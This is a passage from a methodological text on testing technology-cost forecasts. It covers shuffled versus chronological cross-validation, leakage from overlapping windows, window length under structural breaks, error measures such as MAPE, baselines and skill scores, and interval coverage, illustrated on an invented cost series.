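All of these versions test every observation and train on most of the record each time. But they also train on years after the test years, which can turn forecasting into the much easier task of filling a gap. Suppose year 10 of the invented series is missing and a model may use years 9 and 11. The average of their log costs is −0.75, which is exactly the value for year 10. Estimating each of years 7 to 11 from its two neighbours gives a root mean squared error of 0.023. The drift forecast, which used only earlier years, has an error of 0.067 on the same five years.

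There is still a serious argument for shuffling when the model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each value from a fixed number of values just before it. The researcher can turn the record into a list of cases, each consisting of, say, five successive values and the value that followed. Shuffling the cases leaves the order within each one intact. If the model captures all the dependence between one year and the next, its errors are uncorrelated, and it should not matter whether a test case comes before or after the training cases.

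Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) make this argument formally in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*. They show that standard k-fold cross-validation is usable for purely autoregressive models with uncorrelated errors, and in their simulations it performed better than a chronological hold-out. However, Hewamalage and colleagues, who include Bergmeir, note that the result applies only to stationary series, here meaning series whose average, variance and correlations between values do not change over time.

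The result also has a critic. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough when the sample is small. Let $\mu_i$ be the part of observation $i$ that a perfect model could predict, $\varepsilon_i$ the unpredictable shock, and $\tilde{\mu}_i$ the prediction from a model fitted without that observation. The squared error in a leave-one-out test is

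$$\varepsilon_i^2 + 2(\mu_i - \tilde{\mu}_i)\varepsilon_i + (\mu_i - \tilde{\mu}_i)^2$$

The squared shock is the same for every model, and the test should compare the squared gap between $\mu_i$ and $\tilde{\mu}_i$. The comparison is fair only if the middle term averages to zero, which requires the prediction to be unrelated to the shock.

In a time series, the shock in a held-out year is generally related to the prediction for that year. A shock in year 7 affects the values in years 8 and 9, and because the model trains on those years, the shock influences its prediction for year 7. The last observation is the exception, because no later years exist for its shock to affect. A chronological test treats every test year as the last observation by training only on earlier years. Lusompa proves that the bias exists in general but does not estimate its size. The bias disappears as the sample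 grows, but a forecaster with fifteen annual observations can't rely on that.

### Experiments with both kinds of test

Whether these problems matter in practice depends on the data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared eleven ways of estimating forecast error on 62 real-world series. They used each method on the first 70 per cent of a series to estimate the forecasting model's error on the rest. Then they refitted the model to that 70 per cent, measured its true error on the last 30 per cent, and ranked the methods by how close their estimates were to the true error.

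Shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank for estimating error on the 31 stationary series, but it was among the worst methods on the 31 non-stationary series. There, chronological hold-outs gave the best estimates, using either a single hold-out or several at randomly chosen origins. Across all 62 series, cross-validation tended to underestimate the error.

Technology records resemble the non-stationary group. Solar module costs, for instance, fell so steeply that their average in one decade is almost useless for estimating their level in another. But the comparison is loose, because Cerqueira and colleagues used half-hourly, hourly and daily series, typically with thousands of observations, and forecast only one step ahead.

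The result for stationary series has also held up less well than the other result. When the group extended the work to 174 series, shuffled cross-validation was the worst estimator overall, and they recommended blocked cross-validation for stationary data (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021, *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*).

Hewamalage and colleagues object to the choice of forecasting models in these experiments. Many machine-learning models predict poorly outside the range of their training data, and the experimenters did nothing to help them handle trends, so cross-validation may have performed badly partly because the models were poor. The criticism is fair, but it also shows why chronological order matters. Shuffling hides such a model's inability to extrapolate by giving it examples from the whole range of values, whereas a chronological test reveals the problem before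 anyone relies on the forecasts.

Simulation can vary the type of change while keeping everything else the same. *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019) compared eight testing schemes on artificial data, with 1,000 series of 10,000 observations for each of several processes. On stationary autoregressive series, shuffled cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates of a linear model's true error, slightly ahead of an expanding-window test. When the average level of the series followed a random walk, shuffled cross-validation became the worst of the eight. On average, it understated the share of variation left unexplained by the model by nearly ten percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for blocked cross-validation and less than one for the expanding-window test.

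Cross-validation can keep its advantage over chronological tests even when the process changes, as it did when Schnaubelt made the coefficients rise and fall in a cycle. It trains on more observations, which reduces estimation error, but many of them lie far from the test period and may be less relevant to it. This does little damage if the process keeps returning to earlier conditions, but more if it keeps moving away from them, as the cost of an improving technology does.

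Cross-validation works better for choosing a model than for estimating its error. A test that understates every model's error by the same amount will still rank the models correctly. Cerqueira and colleagues examined this for 50 models on 3,111 series. The schemes they compared found the best model only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random pick. But the models selected by shuffled cross-validation had an average error only 0.32 per cent above that of the best model, close to the 0.28 per cent of the leading schemes. A single hold-out was the worst, at 0.58 per cent.

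For the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, the single hold-out again did worst, at 2.25 per cent, against 1.30 per cent for shuffled cross-validation. The study gives good reason to prefer several test periods to one. But even these shorter series had at least 500 observations, so the study is weak evidence about how the methods would rank on a cost record with twenty points.

### Shuffling the yearly changes

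Hewamalage and colleagues recommend k-fold cross-validation for short series, provided that the researcher first deals with any trend and checks the errors for correlation. This advice is relevant to technology records because they are short. The usual way to remove an exponential trend is to take logs and work with the yearly changes. If a technology improves at a constant average rate, these changes are stationary even though its cost is not.

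The invented series has eleven yearly changes. A leave-one-out test predicts each change from the average of the other ten and gives a root mean squared error of 0.050, compared with 0.064 from the rolling-origin test. The error is lower mostly because the leave-one-out test includes the steady early years. On years 7 to 12 alone, its error is 0.066. At a one-year horizon, the two tests therefore give similar errors on the same years, and the leave-one-out test has the benefit of five more test years.

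The agreement does not hold at longer horizons. If the yearly errors were independent, a three-year error would be about $\sqrt{3}$ times a one-year error, or 0.087. The rolling-origin test gave 0.164, although four overlapping forecasts are too few to establish the true figure. The error was larger because the slow years came together and so did the fast ones, which made the yearly errors add up instead of cancelling. Leaving out one change at a time ignores the order of the changes, so it cannot detect this effect.

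Such clustering is also a sign that the errors are correlated, which breaks the condition under which Bergmeir and colleagues justify k-fold. The standard check is the Ljung–Box test for correlation between errors a given number of steps apart, but it needs far more data than most technology records contain. *CVar*, Caceres and Hyndman's manual page for a function that runs k-fold tests on autoregressive models, suggests checking gaps of up to 20 steps in yearly data, and the invented series has only eleven changes. A forecaster with so short a record can use leave-one-out on the yearly changes as a supplementary check one year ahead, but should rely on the rolling-origin errors for longer horizons.

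## Choosing how many past years to fit

The rolling-origin tests of the invented series used an expanding window. A forecaster can instead fit only the most recent years. Including older data makes the estimated trend steadier, but the technology may no longer be improving at the same rate.

### Two meanings of "sliding window"

A sliding window is the stretch of recent data that the forecaster fits at each origin. With a window of five yearly changes, a forecaster at the end of year 9 fits years 4 to 9, and a year later fits years 5 to 10.

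In machine learning, "sliding window" often refers instead to a way of making training examples. The researcher moves a frame along a series and records an input-output pair at each position, such as three years of costs and the three years that followed. The review by Tsai and colleagues includes a study of each kind. Farmer and Lafond refit their model to a moving window of the latest six years, while Xin and colleagues use a sliding window to split patent series for 3,651 technologies into training and test data.

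Sliding a frame along each time series can produce many training examples from a modest data set. Glavackij and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, on monthly counts of new papers in 148 scientific fields. Each example paired 36 months of input with 36 months of output. They moved the frame one month at a time and obtained about 13,000 examples. But neighbouring examples share 71 of their 72 months, so together they contain much less information than the same number of independent examples would. Frames that did not overlap would have given only about two examples per field.

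### Training pairs that cross the cut

Overlapping pairs can carry test data into the training set. Suppose a researcher cuts the invented series after year 9 and uses three-year inputs with three-year outputs, which gives seven pairs. The four pairs that start in years 1 to 4 end by year 9 and are safe to train on. The pair that starts in year 7 is a proper test, because its input covers years 7 to 9 and its output covers years 10 to 12. The pairs that start in years 5 and 6 end in years 10 and 11, so training on either would expose the model to costs it is supposed to predict. Shuffling all seven pairs before dividing them might do the same.

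The simplest remedy is to discard the pairs whose outputs straddle the cut, which leaves a gap. If each output covers $H$ years, the researcher loses $H - 1$ pairs, here two. The test pair's inputs may still come from the training period, because a forecaster at the end of year 9 would know those costs.

A stricter remedy is to move the frame by its full length each time. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting computer network intrusions, does this with frames of 20 records, so no record appears in two frames. This works when data are plentiful, but it would leave only two six-year pairs in a twelve-year cost series.

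Overlap can also interfere with training. The model in *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026) forecasts partly by looking up similar stretches of the past. Without a safeguard, it could find nearly the same stretch shifted by one step, along with the values it is supposed to predict, and learn only to copy them. Training therefore excludes matches from nearby dates.

Straddling pairs distort scores more in some tests than in others. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, trained a neural network on 1,462 days of temperature records and compared cutting the pairs before and after dividing the data. In ten-fold cross-validation, cutting the pairs first lowered the apparent error by up to 20.5 per cent, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. With a simple 80/20 split, the effect was typically below 5 per cent. One would expect a smaller effect there, since a simple split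 has one boundary for pairs to cross, while most folds have two. These percentages come from a single series with a strong yearly cycle, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in technology data.

A researcher with data on many technologies can also split it by technology, keeping all pairs from the same technology on the same side of the split. Glavackij and colleagues set aside a random tenth of their fields this way. They argued that a chronological split would never train the network on the late part of a field's history or test it on the early part.

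Splitting the data by technology prevents pairs from the same series from appearing in both the training and test sets, but series in one set may still be related to series in the other. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a possible example in a collection of data sets that researchers use to train and test general forecasting models. Some of the models trained on Australian weather data from a period that includes April 2015, the test month for Australian electricity demand. Weather affects electricity use, so the training data may contain information about the test values.

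The same concern applies to the paper counts. On the fields set aside for testing, the neural network had a mean percentage error of 41.5, against 55.0 for the ARIMA baseline. But the network had learned from other fields' later years, while the ARIMA model used only the months before each forecast. If something raised or lowered output in many fields at once, the network had an advantage that no forecaster would have had at the time. Ruling this out requires dividing the data by date as well as by technology.

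### How window length affects the error

For the random walk with drift, a short derivation shows what a longer window gains. Let $m$ be the number of yearly changes in the window, $\tau$ the horizon in years and $K$ the yearly volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the yearly shocks $n_i$. The true drift is $\mu$ and the forecaster's estimate of it is $\hat{\mu}$. Farmer and Lafond write the forecast error as

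$$\mathcal{E} = \tau(\mu - \hat{\mu}) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+\tau} n_i$$

The sum contains the shocks that arrive after the forecast origin. There are $\tau$ of them, each with variance $K^2$, so if they are independent their total has variance $K^2\tau$. The rest of the error comes from the drift estimate. An average of $m$ independent changes has variance $K^2/m$, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by $\tau$, which turns this into $K^2\tau^2/m$. Past and future shocks are unrelated, so the two variances add up:

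$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Using more past data reduces the $\tau^2/m$ term but not the $\tau$ term, which reflects events that have not happened yet. The $\tau^2/m$ term matters most at long horizons because it grows with the square of the horizon. When the horizon equals the window length, the two terms are equal, and half the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift.

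For a technology with $K = 0.10$ and a five-year horizon, future shocks contribute 0.050 to the expected squared log error. A window of five changes adds another 0.050, for a total of 0.100. A window of fifteen changes adds only 0.017, for a total of 0.067. The benefit of extra years shrinks quickly. Going from five changes to ten reduces the error by 0.025, and going from ten to fifteen reduces it by another 0.008.

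These figures assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in their data tend to be positively correlated, which makes errors larger. With the correlation that best matched their forecast errors, their extended formula gives 0.163 for five changes and 0.114 for fifteen, so the long window has an even larger advantage.

### When the rate of improvement has changed

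The formula always favours the longest window because it assumes that the drift never changes. Suppose instead that the drift changed by $\delta$ at some point, and that only the last $k$ of the $m$ changes came after this structural break. The other $m - k$ changes still reflect the old drift, so the average misses the new drift by $\delta(m-k)/m$. Over $\tau$ years this grows into a systematic error of $\tau\delta(m-k)/m$, and squaring it gives the term to add:

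$$E[\mathcal{E}^2] = K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) + \tau^2\delta^2\left(\frac{m-k}{m}\right)^2$$

In the next table, $K = 0.10$ and $\tau = 5$ as before, and the break comes five years before the forecast origin. The window of five changes then contains only data from after the break, while ten of the fifteen changes in the longer window come from before it. The last column is for the average of the two forecasts.

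| Change in drift, $\delta$ | Five changes | Fifteen changes | Average of the two forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.094 | 0.082 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.103 |

A change of 0.05 is large in practice. For example, a cost that had been falling by about 10 per cent a year would now fall by about 14 per cent. The window with ten outdated changes still forecasts slightly better than the window with none, because its steadier estimate more than makes up for the bias. When the change is 0.10, the bias outweighs this benefit, and the long window's expected squared error is 78 per cent higher than the short window's.

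The best window usually lies between these two. Minimising the formula over $m$ gives

$$m^* = \frac{k}{1 - K^2/(2k\delta^2)}$$

provided that $\delta$ is larger than $K/\sqrt{2k}$, which is 0.032 here. For smaller breaks, the forecaster should use every year available. For $\delta = 0.05$ the best window is eight changes, three of them from before the break, and the expected squared error is 0.090. For $\delta = 0.10$ it is six changes. The horizon does not appear in this formula, because it multiplies the bias and the error in the drift estimate equally. A forecaster with this model therefore has no reason to use a longer window just because the forecast reaches further ahead.

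*Model Instability and Choice of Observation Window* finds a similar dependence for economic forecasting models. The window with the smallest expected error depends on the size of the break and how long ago it happened, so it changes over time. The paper proposes choosing the window with a test that searches for breaks backwards from the latest data.

With a short record, such a test may not find much. Suppose that the forecaster somehow knows the date of the break and needs to estimate only its size, by comparing the average change in the last five years with the average in the ten years before. The standard error of that comparison is

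$$K\sqrt{\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{m-k}} = 0.10\sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{10}} = 0.055$$

The two windows forecast equally well when the break is exactly this size. A conventional significance test requires a difference of about two standard errors, or 0.11. It would therefore miss a break of 0.10 more often than not, even though a break that large makes the long window much worse. In practice the forecaster must also estimate the date of the break, which makes detection harder.

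Averaging forecasts from several windows avoids having to choose one. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick find that averaging usually lowers both the bias and the root mean square error when forecasting random walks whose drift or volatility changes. The last column of the table shows why averaging suits a forecaster who is unsure about a break. For $\delta = 0.05$, the average does better than any single window could. For $\delta = 0.10$, it is almost as good as the five-change window, and with no break it is not far behind the fifteen-change window.

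### Evidence from technology costs

Whether long windows work depends on how often and how sharply rates of improvement change. Farmer and Lafond tested this on the 53 technologies in their collection that had clearly improved. Their main hindcast used windows of five changes so that they could make many forecasts. They then compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes. Errors fell as the window grew, roughly as a model with constant drift and volatility predicts, and were lowest with 16 changes.

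This is good evidence that old data are worth keeping on average. If large breaks were common, the longer windows should have lost accuracy at some point. But Farmer and Lafond note several clear breaks in their data, and a shorter window may well have been better for the technologies that had them.

Lengthening the window also changes which technologies are compared. A series needs at least $m + 2$ yearly values to supply one forecast. All 53 technologies have enough data for a window of four changes, but only 20 do for a window of 16, going by the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 but only 8 of the 20. Some of the fall in error could therefore come from losing technologies that were harder to forecast. Farmer and Lafond saw the same pattern when they extended the test to windows of 35 changes, but only five technologies remained at that length.

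Part of the improvement also has nothing to do with better forecasts of cost. To compare steady technologies with volatile ones, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the volatility estimated from the same window. A small window sometimes gives a volatility estimate that is far too low, which makes the divided error very large. With independent shocks, this multiplies the expected squared error by

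$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

which is 3 for a window of four changes and 1.15 for a window of sixteen. At a one-year horizon, almost all of the predicted improvement comes from this factor, since the better drift estimate lowers the squared error by only 15 per cent. At twenty years, the better drift estimate matters about as much as the factor does. The test therefore supports long windows more strongly for long-range cost forecasts than for forecasts of next year's cost.

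### Window lengths on the example series

The next table scores the drift forecast on the invented series with several windows, though a single short series isn't enough to decide how many past years to fit. Every window uses the same forecast origins, years 6 to 11 for the one-year horizon and years 6 to 9 for the three-year horizon. Otherwise, forecasts with longer windows would start later and be tested on different years.

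| Yearly changes in the window | Error one year ahead | Error three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 0.251 |
| 3 | 0.070 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 0.072 | 0.205 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.188 |
| All earlier changes (expanding window) | 0.064 | 0.164 |

For forecasts one year ahead, the five-change sliding window has an error of 0.071, compared with 0.064 for the expanding window. This is too little evidence to conclude that fitting more past years gives better forecasts for this technology. There are only six forecasts, and the two methods make the same forecast from year 6, when only five changes exist. Most of the difference comes from origins 9 to 11, just after the plateau. The sliding window has dropped some of the steady early years, so the slow years weigh more heavily in its average and it predicts too small a fall in cost. If the plateau had been the start of a lasting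 slowdown, the same weighting would have made the sliding window more accurate.

The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If the drift were constant, the sliding window's one-year error would, by the formula, be about 3 per cent larger than the expanding window's. The observed difference is 10 per cent, so most of it reflects this particular sequence of shocks.

The single-change window assumes that next year's change will equal this year's. It has the lowest error of any window one year ahead, helped by the clustering of slow and fast years. Three years ahead, its error is 45 per cent higher than the expanding window's, so a researcher who reported only the one-year score would hide how fragile the method is.

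### Trying many windows and reporting the best

Searching over window lengths inflates results much as searching over cuts does. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, study the problem in economics, where researchers commonly report results for only one window length. Among the studies of monthly exchange rates that they list, windows range from 93 to 216 months.

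They warn that a researcher who picks one window length arbitrarily may miss a real improvement in forecasts that another length would have revealed, and that one who reports only the best of many lengths may be reporting a result that is due to luck.

Rossi and Inoue measured the effect of luck by simulating series of 200 observations in which the hypothesis under test was true, so any significant result was a false positive. They used three common tests, each at a nominal 5 per cent level. When the researcher tried every window length from 30 to 170 observations and kept the most significant result, the false-positive rate was between 17.5 and 25.3 per cent, depending on the test. With only five window lengths, it was still between 12.9 and 14.5 per cent. Longer series do not solve the problem, because the excess remains in their large-sample calculations.

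Their remedy works like the correction for searching over cuts. The researcher computes the test statistic for every window size in a wide range (they recommend 15 to 85 per cent of the sample), then compares either the largest value or the average with an adjusted threshold. In a two-sided comparison of two models, neither of which is a special case of the other, the threshold rises from the usual 1.96 for a single window to 2.754 for the largest value over all windows. The adjusted thresholds reduced false-positive rates in the same simulations to between 3 and 6 per cent.

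The correction can make a test less able to detect real differences, but it also protects against a bad choice of window. In one simulation, an extra variable improved the forecasts only during the first 80 of 200 observations. A test with a 20-observation window detected the improvement 93 per cent of the time, and one with an 80-observation window only 23 per cent. The corrected test, based on the largest value, detected it 94 per cent of the time. In a comparison of two separate models, where one had the advantage for the first 120 observations, the corrected test detected the difference 30 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for a 20-observation window and 5 per cent for a 120-observation window.

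Rossi and Inoue also used the method to test whether economic models forecast exchange rates better than "no change". With a single window of 120 months, a model based on interest rates beat "no change" in two of eight countries. When they used the largest test value over all windows and the stricter threshold, it did so in six. They conclude that the evidence for such models is stronger than it had seemed, mostly because the models do well with short windows. But when they averaged the test values over windows instead, the same model beat "no change" in only one country. The models' success therefore depends heavily on the window, and a forecaster would have had to choose a good one in advance.

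The 2.754 threshold, like the corrected thresholds for cuts, is unsafe for a record of fifteen annual values, because the smallest sample in the simulations has 50 observations and some of the tests performed badly even at that size. As with cuts, a simpler remedy is to choose the window length in advance or report the score for every length tried. A forecaster with records for many technologies can also choose the length using some of them and score it on the others.

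## Scoring the forecasts: error measures, baselines and intervals

All the scores for the invented series so far are root mean squared log errors. That measure suits a cost that changes by factors, but it would be a poor choice for a benchmark score. It is also hard to judge whether an error is large without comparing it with the error of a simple baseline.

### Matching the measure to the indicator

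Log error depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. Whether a product costs one dollar or a million, the log error is 0.69 if it turns out twice as expensive as forecast and −0.69 if it turns out half as expensive. Log error therefore works well for unit costs, storage capacity and other quantities that change multiplicatively.

Farmer and Lafond point out that converting a log forecast back to dollars gives a forecast of the median cost. The mean is higher, because costs can overshoot by more dollars than they undershoot. If the log forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5, the mean is about 13 per cent above the median, which matters to someone budgeting for many such purchases.

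Forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, while forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, so the choice of error measure can change which method scores best. Hewamalage and colleagues found published comparisons in which the researchers had fitted their own method to minimise absolute errors and its rivals to minimise squared errors, then scored all of them on absolute error. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to how well it forecasts.

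Patent counts can be zero, and zero has no logarithm. A common remedy is to add one to both the forecast and the actual count. This hardly matters for counts in the hundreds but shrinks errors in small counts. If the forecast is three patents and the actual count is one, adding one to both changes the log error from −1.10 to −0.69.

For a score between 0 and 100 per cent, absolute error in percentage points is safer than log error. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI system will answer 90 per cent of questions correctly, and it answers 95 per cent. The log error is 0.05 if the researcher records the share of right answers and −0.69 if they record the share of wrong ones. The absolute error is five points either way. But absolute errors shrink as scores approach the ceiling, so even a poor method can look accurate there.

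### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, divides each error by the actual value:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is popular and easy to explain, but it fails when actual values are close to zero. If a forecast is three patents too high, the error is 300 per cent when the actual number is one, but 0.75 per cent when it is 400. Hewamalage and colleagues list papers that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, where the results mean very little. A technology forecaster can make the same mistake by taking logs before calculating MAPE. Most of the log costs in the invented series lie between −1 and 0, and the first is exactly 0, so calculating its percentage error would require dividing by zero.

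MAPE also penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. In *Errors on Percentage Errors*, Hyndman (2025) traces this problem back forty years to Armstrong. No positive forecast can be too low by more than 100 per cent. A forecast of a tenth of the actual value has an error of 90 per cent, while a forecast of ten times the actual value has an error of 900 per cent.

A forecaster can exploit this by forecasting low. Suppose a cost of 100 is equally likely to halve or to double. A forecast of 100 has an expected percentage error of 75%, but a forecast of 50 has an expected error of only 37.5%. Choosing methods by MAPE therefore favours low forecasts, which for unit costs are too optimistic about progress.

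The "symmetric" version of MAPE divides the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value, so forecasts of half and twice the actual value both have an error of 67 per cent. But the error cannot exceed 200 per cent, so a forecast of 400 times the actual value has less than twice the error of a forecast of four times the actual value.

### When a few forecasts fail badly

Glavackij and colleagues' study of scientific paper counts shows how much the choice of average can matter. For each of 148 fields, they made one three-year forecast after the first third of the record and another after the first two thirds. The table gives the mean and median percentage errors.

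| Forecasts | S-curve, mean / median | ARIMA, mean / median | Neural network, mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 984.8 / 36.3 | 49.6 / 38.2 | – |
| Test fields only | 2,955.8 / 36.2 | 55.0 / 33.7 | 41.5 / 32.5 |
| Test fields, early forecasts | 5,876.4 / 42.9 | 60.2 / 51.5 | 42.6 / 31.6 |
| Test fields, later forecasts | 35.2 / 22.9 | 49.7 / 26.7 | 39.0 / 24.9 |

Across all fields, the S-curve has a slightly lower median error than ARIMA but a mean error about twenty times as high. A few failed fits can raise the mean this much. If 290 of the 296 forecasts had errors of 50 per cent, the other six would need to average about 46,000 per cent to produce the S-curve's mean. Glavackij and colleagues attribute the failures to early records with little growth. The fitting procedure could place the start of an exponential rise just after the last observation, which did not worsen the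 fit but made the forecast badly wrong.

These failures are all large overestimates, for which percentage error has no upper limit. A forecast that is 46,000 per cent too high has a log error of about −6, which is still terrible but would not dominate an average the way the percentage error does.

The median has the opposite fault, since a method could be badly wrong in four cases out of ten without moving it much. Those cases matter to someone who needs a single forecast for a new technology, so a researcher should report the mean, the median and the number of very large errors.

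The study's advice to prefer ARIMA to S-curves depends on the early forecasts, because the S-curve had the lowest mean and median errors on later forecasts in the test fields. The neural network's gains, given in the abstract as 13.5 and 18 per cent, are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the network's mean error was 25 per cent lower than ARIMA's overall and 29 per cent lower on early forecasts. When the researchers measured errors in papers per month instead, ARIMA had the lower median, 8.8 against 9.4.

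### Comparing series of different sizes

Averaging errors in their original units lets the series with the largest values determine the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite a re-examination of the M-Competition by Chatfield, who found that five of the 1,001 series dominated the rankings by root mean squared error.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing each error by the average one-step error of a "no change" forecast in the training period. In the invented series, log cost moved by an average of 0.075 a year up to year 9. The drift forecast for year 12 missed by 0.215, so its scaled error is 2.9. A scaled error above 1 does not show that a three-year forecast did worse than "no change", because the divisor is a one-year error. The "no change" forecast for year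 12 has a scaled error of 5.9.

Scaling by past changes can mislead if the researcher has not taken logs. A yearly record of solar module prices starting in 1956 would have an average change of over $30 a year, almost all of it from the early decades. A forecast of $8.20 for 2013 would then have a scaled error of only about 0.2, even though it is ten times the actual price of $0.82. Similarly, Hewamalage and colleagues note that dividing by the average level of a series works only if the series has little or no trend. Comparing volatile technologies with steady ones takes further adjustment, which matters most when a researcher pools many technologies.

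### Baselines and skill scores

Three baselines are useful for technology indicators: "no change", drift, and last year's growth repeated. A skill score compares a method with one of them:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the method}}{\text{mean squared error of the baseline}}$$

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one as accurate as the baseline, and below 0 for a worse one. For the six one-year drift forecasts of the invented series, the mean squared log error is 0.00415, against 0.01167 for the "no change" baseline, so the skill score is 1 − 0.00415/0.01167 = 0.64.

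That number depends heavily on the baseline:

| Method and baseline | Skill one year ahead |
|---|---|
| Drift against "no change" | 0.64 |
| Drift against last year's growth repeated | −0.65 |
| Fitted line against "no change" | 0.23 |
| Fitted line against drift | −1.15 |

For a cost that has fallen steadily for years, a "no change" forecast is too easy to beat, and drift is the fairer test. A researcher could truthfully report that the fitted line has positive skill against "no change" and leave out that the simpler drift forecast had less than half the line's squared error. Repeating last year's growth is a fragile baseline, since it amounts to fitting a window of one yearly change. Three years ahead, drift has a skill of 0.52 against it.

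The skill score also depends on the error measure. Using absolute instead of squared errors lowers the skill of the same drift forecasts against "no change" from 0.64 to 0.34.

Hewamalage and colleagues show that researchers can overlook a model's poor forecasts when they leave out an obvious baseline. Autoformer is a neural network for long-range forecasting. Its developers tested it on daily exchange rates up to 720 days ahead but did not compare it with a forecast of "no change". At 720 days, Autoformer's published mean squared error was 1.447, while "no change" scored 0.817. Several later papers used the same data and also omitted the baseline. One of them reported an error of 0.727 for a model called FiLM, which would have beaten "no change", but five attempts to reproduce the result gave errors between 1.10 and 1.49.

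A baseline can also be badly chosen. Informer, another neural network, beat a standard ARIMA model on hourly transformer temperatures, with an error of 0.269 against 0.659. That ARIMA model could not represent daily or yearly cycles. When Hewamalage and colleagues added them, its error fell to 0.140. The paper-count study has a milder form of this problem. Its ARIMA model had no differencing step, the usual way to handle a trend, and the study did not compare the model with drift or "no change".

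Neither a chart nor $R^2$ can replace a baseline. One-year "no change" forecasts are the actual series shifted by a year. On a chart they seem to follow the actual values closely, because the eye notices the small horizontal gap more than the vertical one. For years 7 to 12 of the invented series, the squared correlation between these forecasts and the actual log costs is 0.96, even though the method never predicts any improvement.

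### A 50-year hindcast of economic growth

The origin and the baseline both matter in a hindcast of the world economy by Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*. Garrett treats civilisation as a physical system whose wealth is the sum of all past inflation-adjusted output. If $\eta$ is the yearly growth rate of that wealth, the model is

$$\frac{d\ln\eta}{dt} = \eta_{\text{tech}} - 2\eta$$

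and economic growth equals $\eta$ plus the left-hand side. In the 1950s, $\eta$ averaged 0.9 per cent and rose by 3.3 per cent a year, which gives $\eta_{\text{tech}} = 3.3 + 2 \times 0.9 = 5.1$ per cent. Holding that value fixed from 1960, the model predicts that economic growth will slow as it approaches half of 5.1 per cent.

The hindcast gave growth of 2.8 per cent a year for 2000 to 2010, compared with an actual 2.6 per cent. The baseline assumed that the 1950s growth rate of 4.0 per cent would persist. Garrett reports a skill score of 91 per cent, using absolute errors instead of squared ones. The rounded figures give 1 − 0.2/1.4, or 86 per cent, so differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point in the growth rates noticeably change the score.

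Coming so close after fifty years is impressive, but the score is weaker evidence than it seems because it rests on one origin and one decade of outcomes, and the baseline came from a period of unusually fast growth. A forecaster in 1960 who guessed 3 per cent would have scored 71 per cent. Garrett's data show growth closer to 3 per cent after 1980, so a persistence forecast made in 1990 would have missed by only about 0.4 points. A model that again missed by 0.2 points would then score 50 per cent. The paper also reports high skill for $\eta$ and for its rate of change, but economic growth is the sum of these two, so the three scores are not independent.

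It is also unclear why the hindcast worked. When Garrett estimated $\eta_{\text{tech}}$ separately from energy reserves, raw materials and inflation, it was far from constant, at 7.0 per cent a year for 1950 to 1970 and only 0.8 per cent for the next twenty years. Garrett suggests that new technology takes decades to spread, which would smooth out these changes, and acknowledges that the hindcast's high skill owes something to a post-war burst of energy discoveries. Hindcasts from several other origins would help to show whether the skill came from a sound model or a fortunate starting date.

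### Coverage and width

Many forecasts come with a range, such as one that should contain the actual value 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside their ranges. For one-year drift forecasts, Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives the range

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} \pm c\,\hat{K}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{m}}$$

where $\hat{K}$ is the standard deviation of the $m$ yearly changes in the training period. The multiplier $c$ comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating $\hat{K}$ from few data.

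| Origin | Log error | Half-width of 95% range | Inside? | Forecast probability of a value this low or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 6 | 0.080 | 0.048 | No | 0.995 |
| Year 7 | 0.077 | 0.099 | Yes | 0.95 |
| Year 8 | 0.006 | 0.114 | Yes | 0.55 |
| Year 9 | −0.075 | 0.101 | Yes | 0.06 |
| Year 10 | −0.067 | 0.110 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Year 11 | −0.050 | 0.113 | Yes | 0.17 |

Five of the six ranges contain the actual value, which is 83 per cent coverage, but six outcomes are far too few to show whether the true rate is 95 per cent. The one miss was at the first origin, where five nearly equal yearly changes made the technology look much steadier than it was.

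Coverage needs to be read together with width, because a wide enough range will cover any outcome. A forecaster can even achieve exactly 95 per cent coverage with useless ranges, by making nineteen out of twenty extremely wide and the twentieth extremely narrow.

### The probability integral transform

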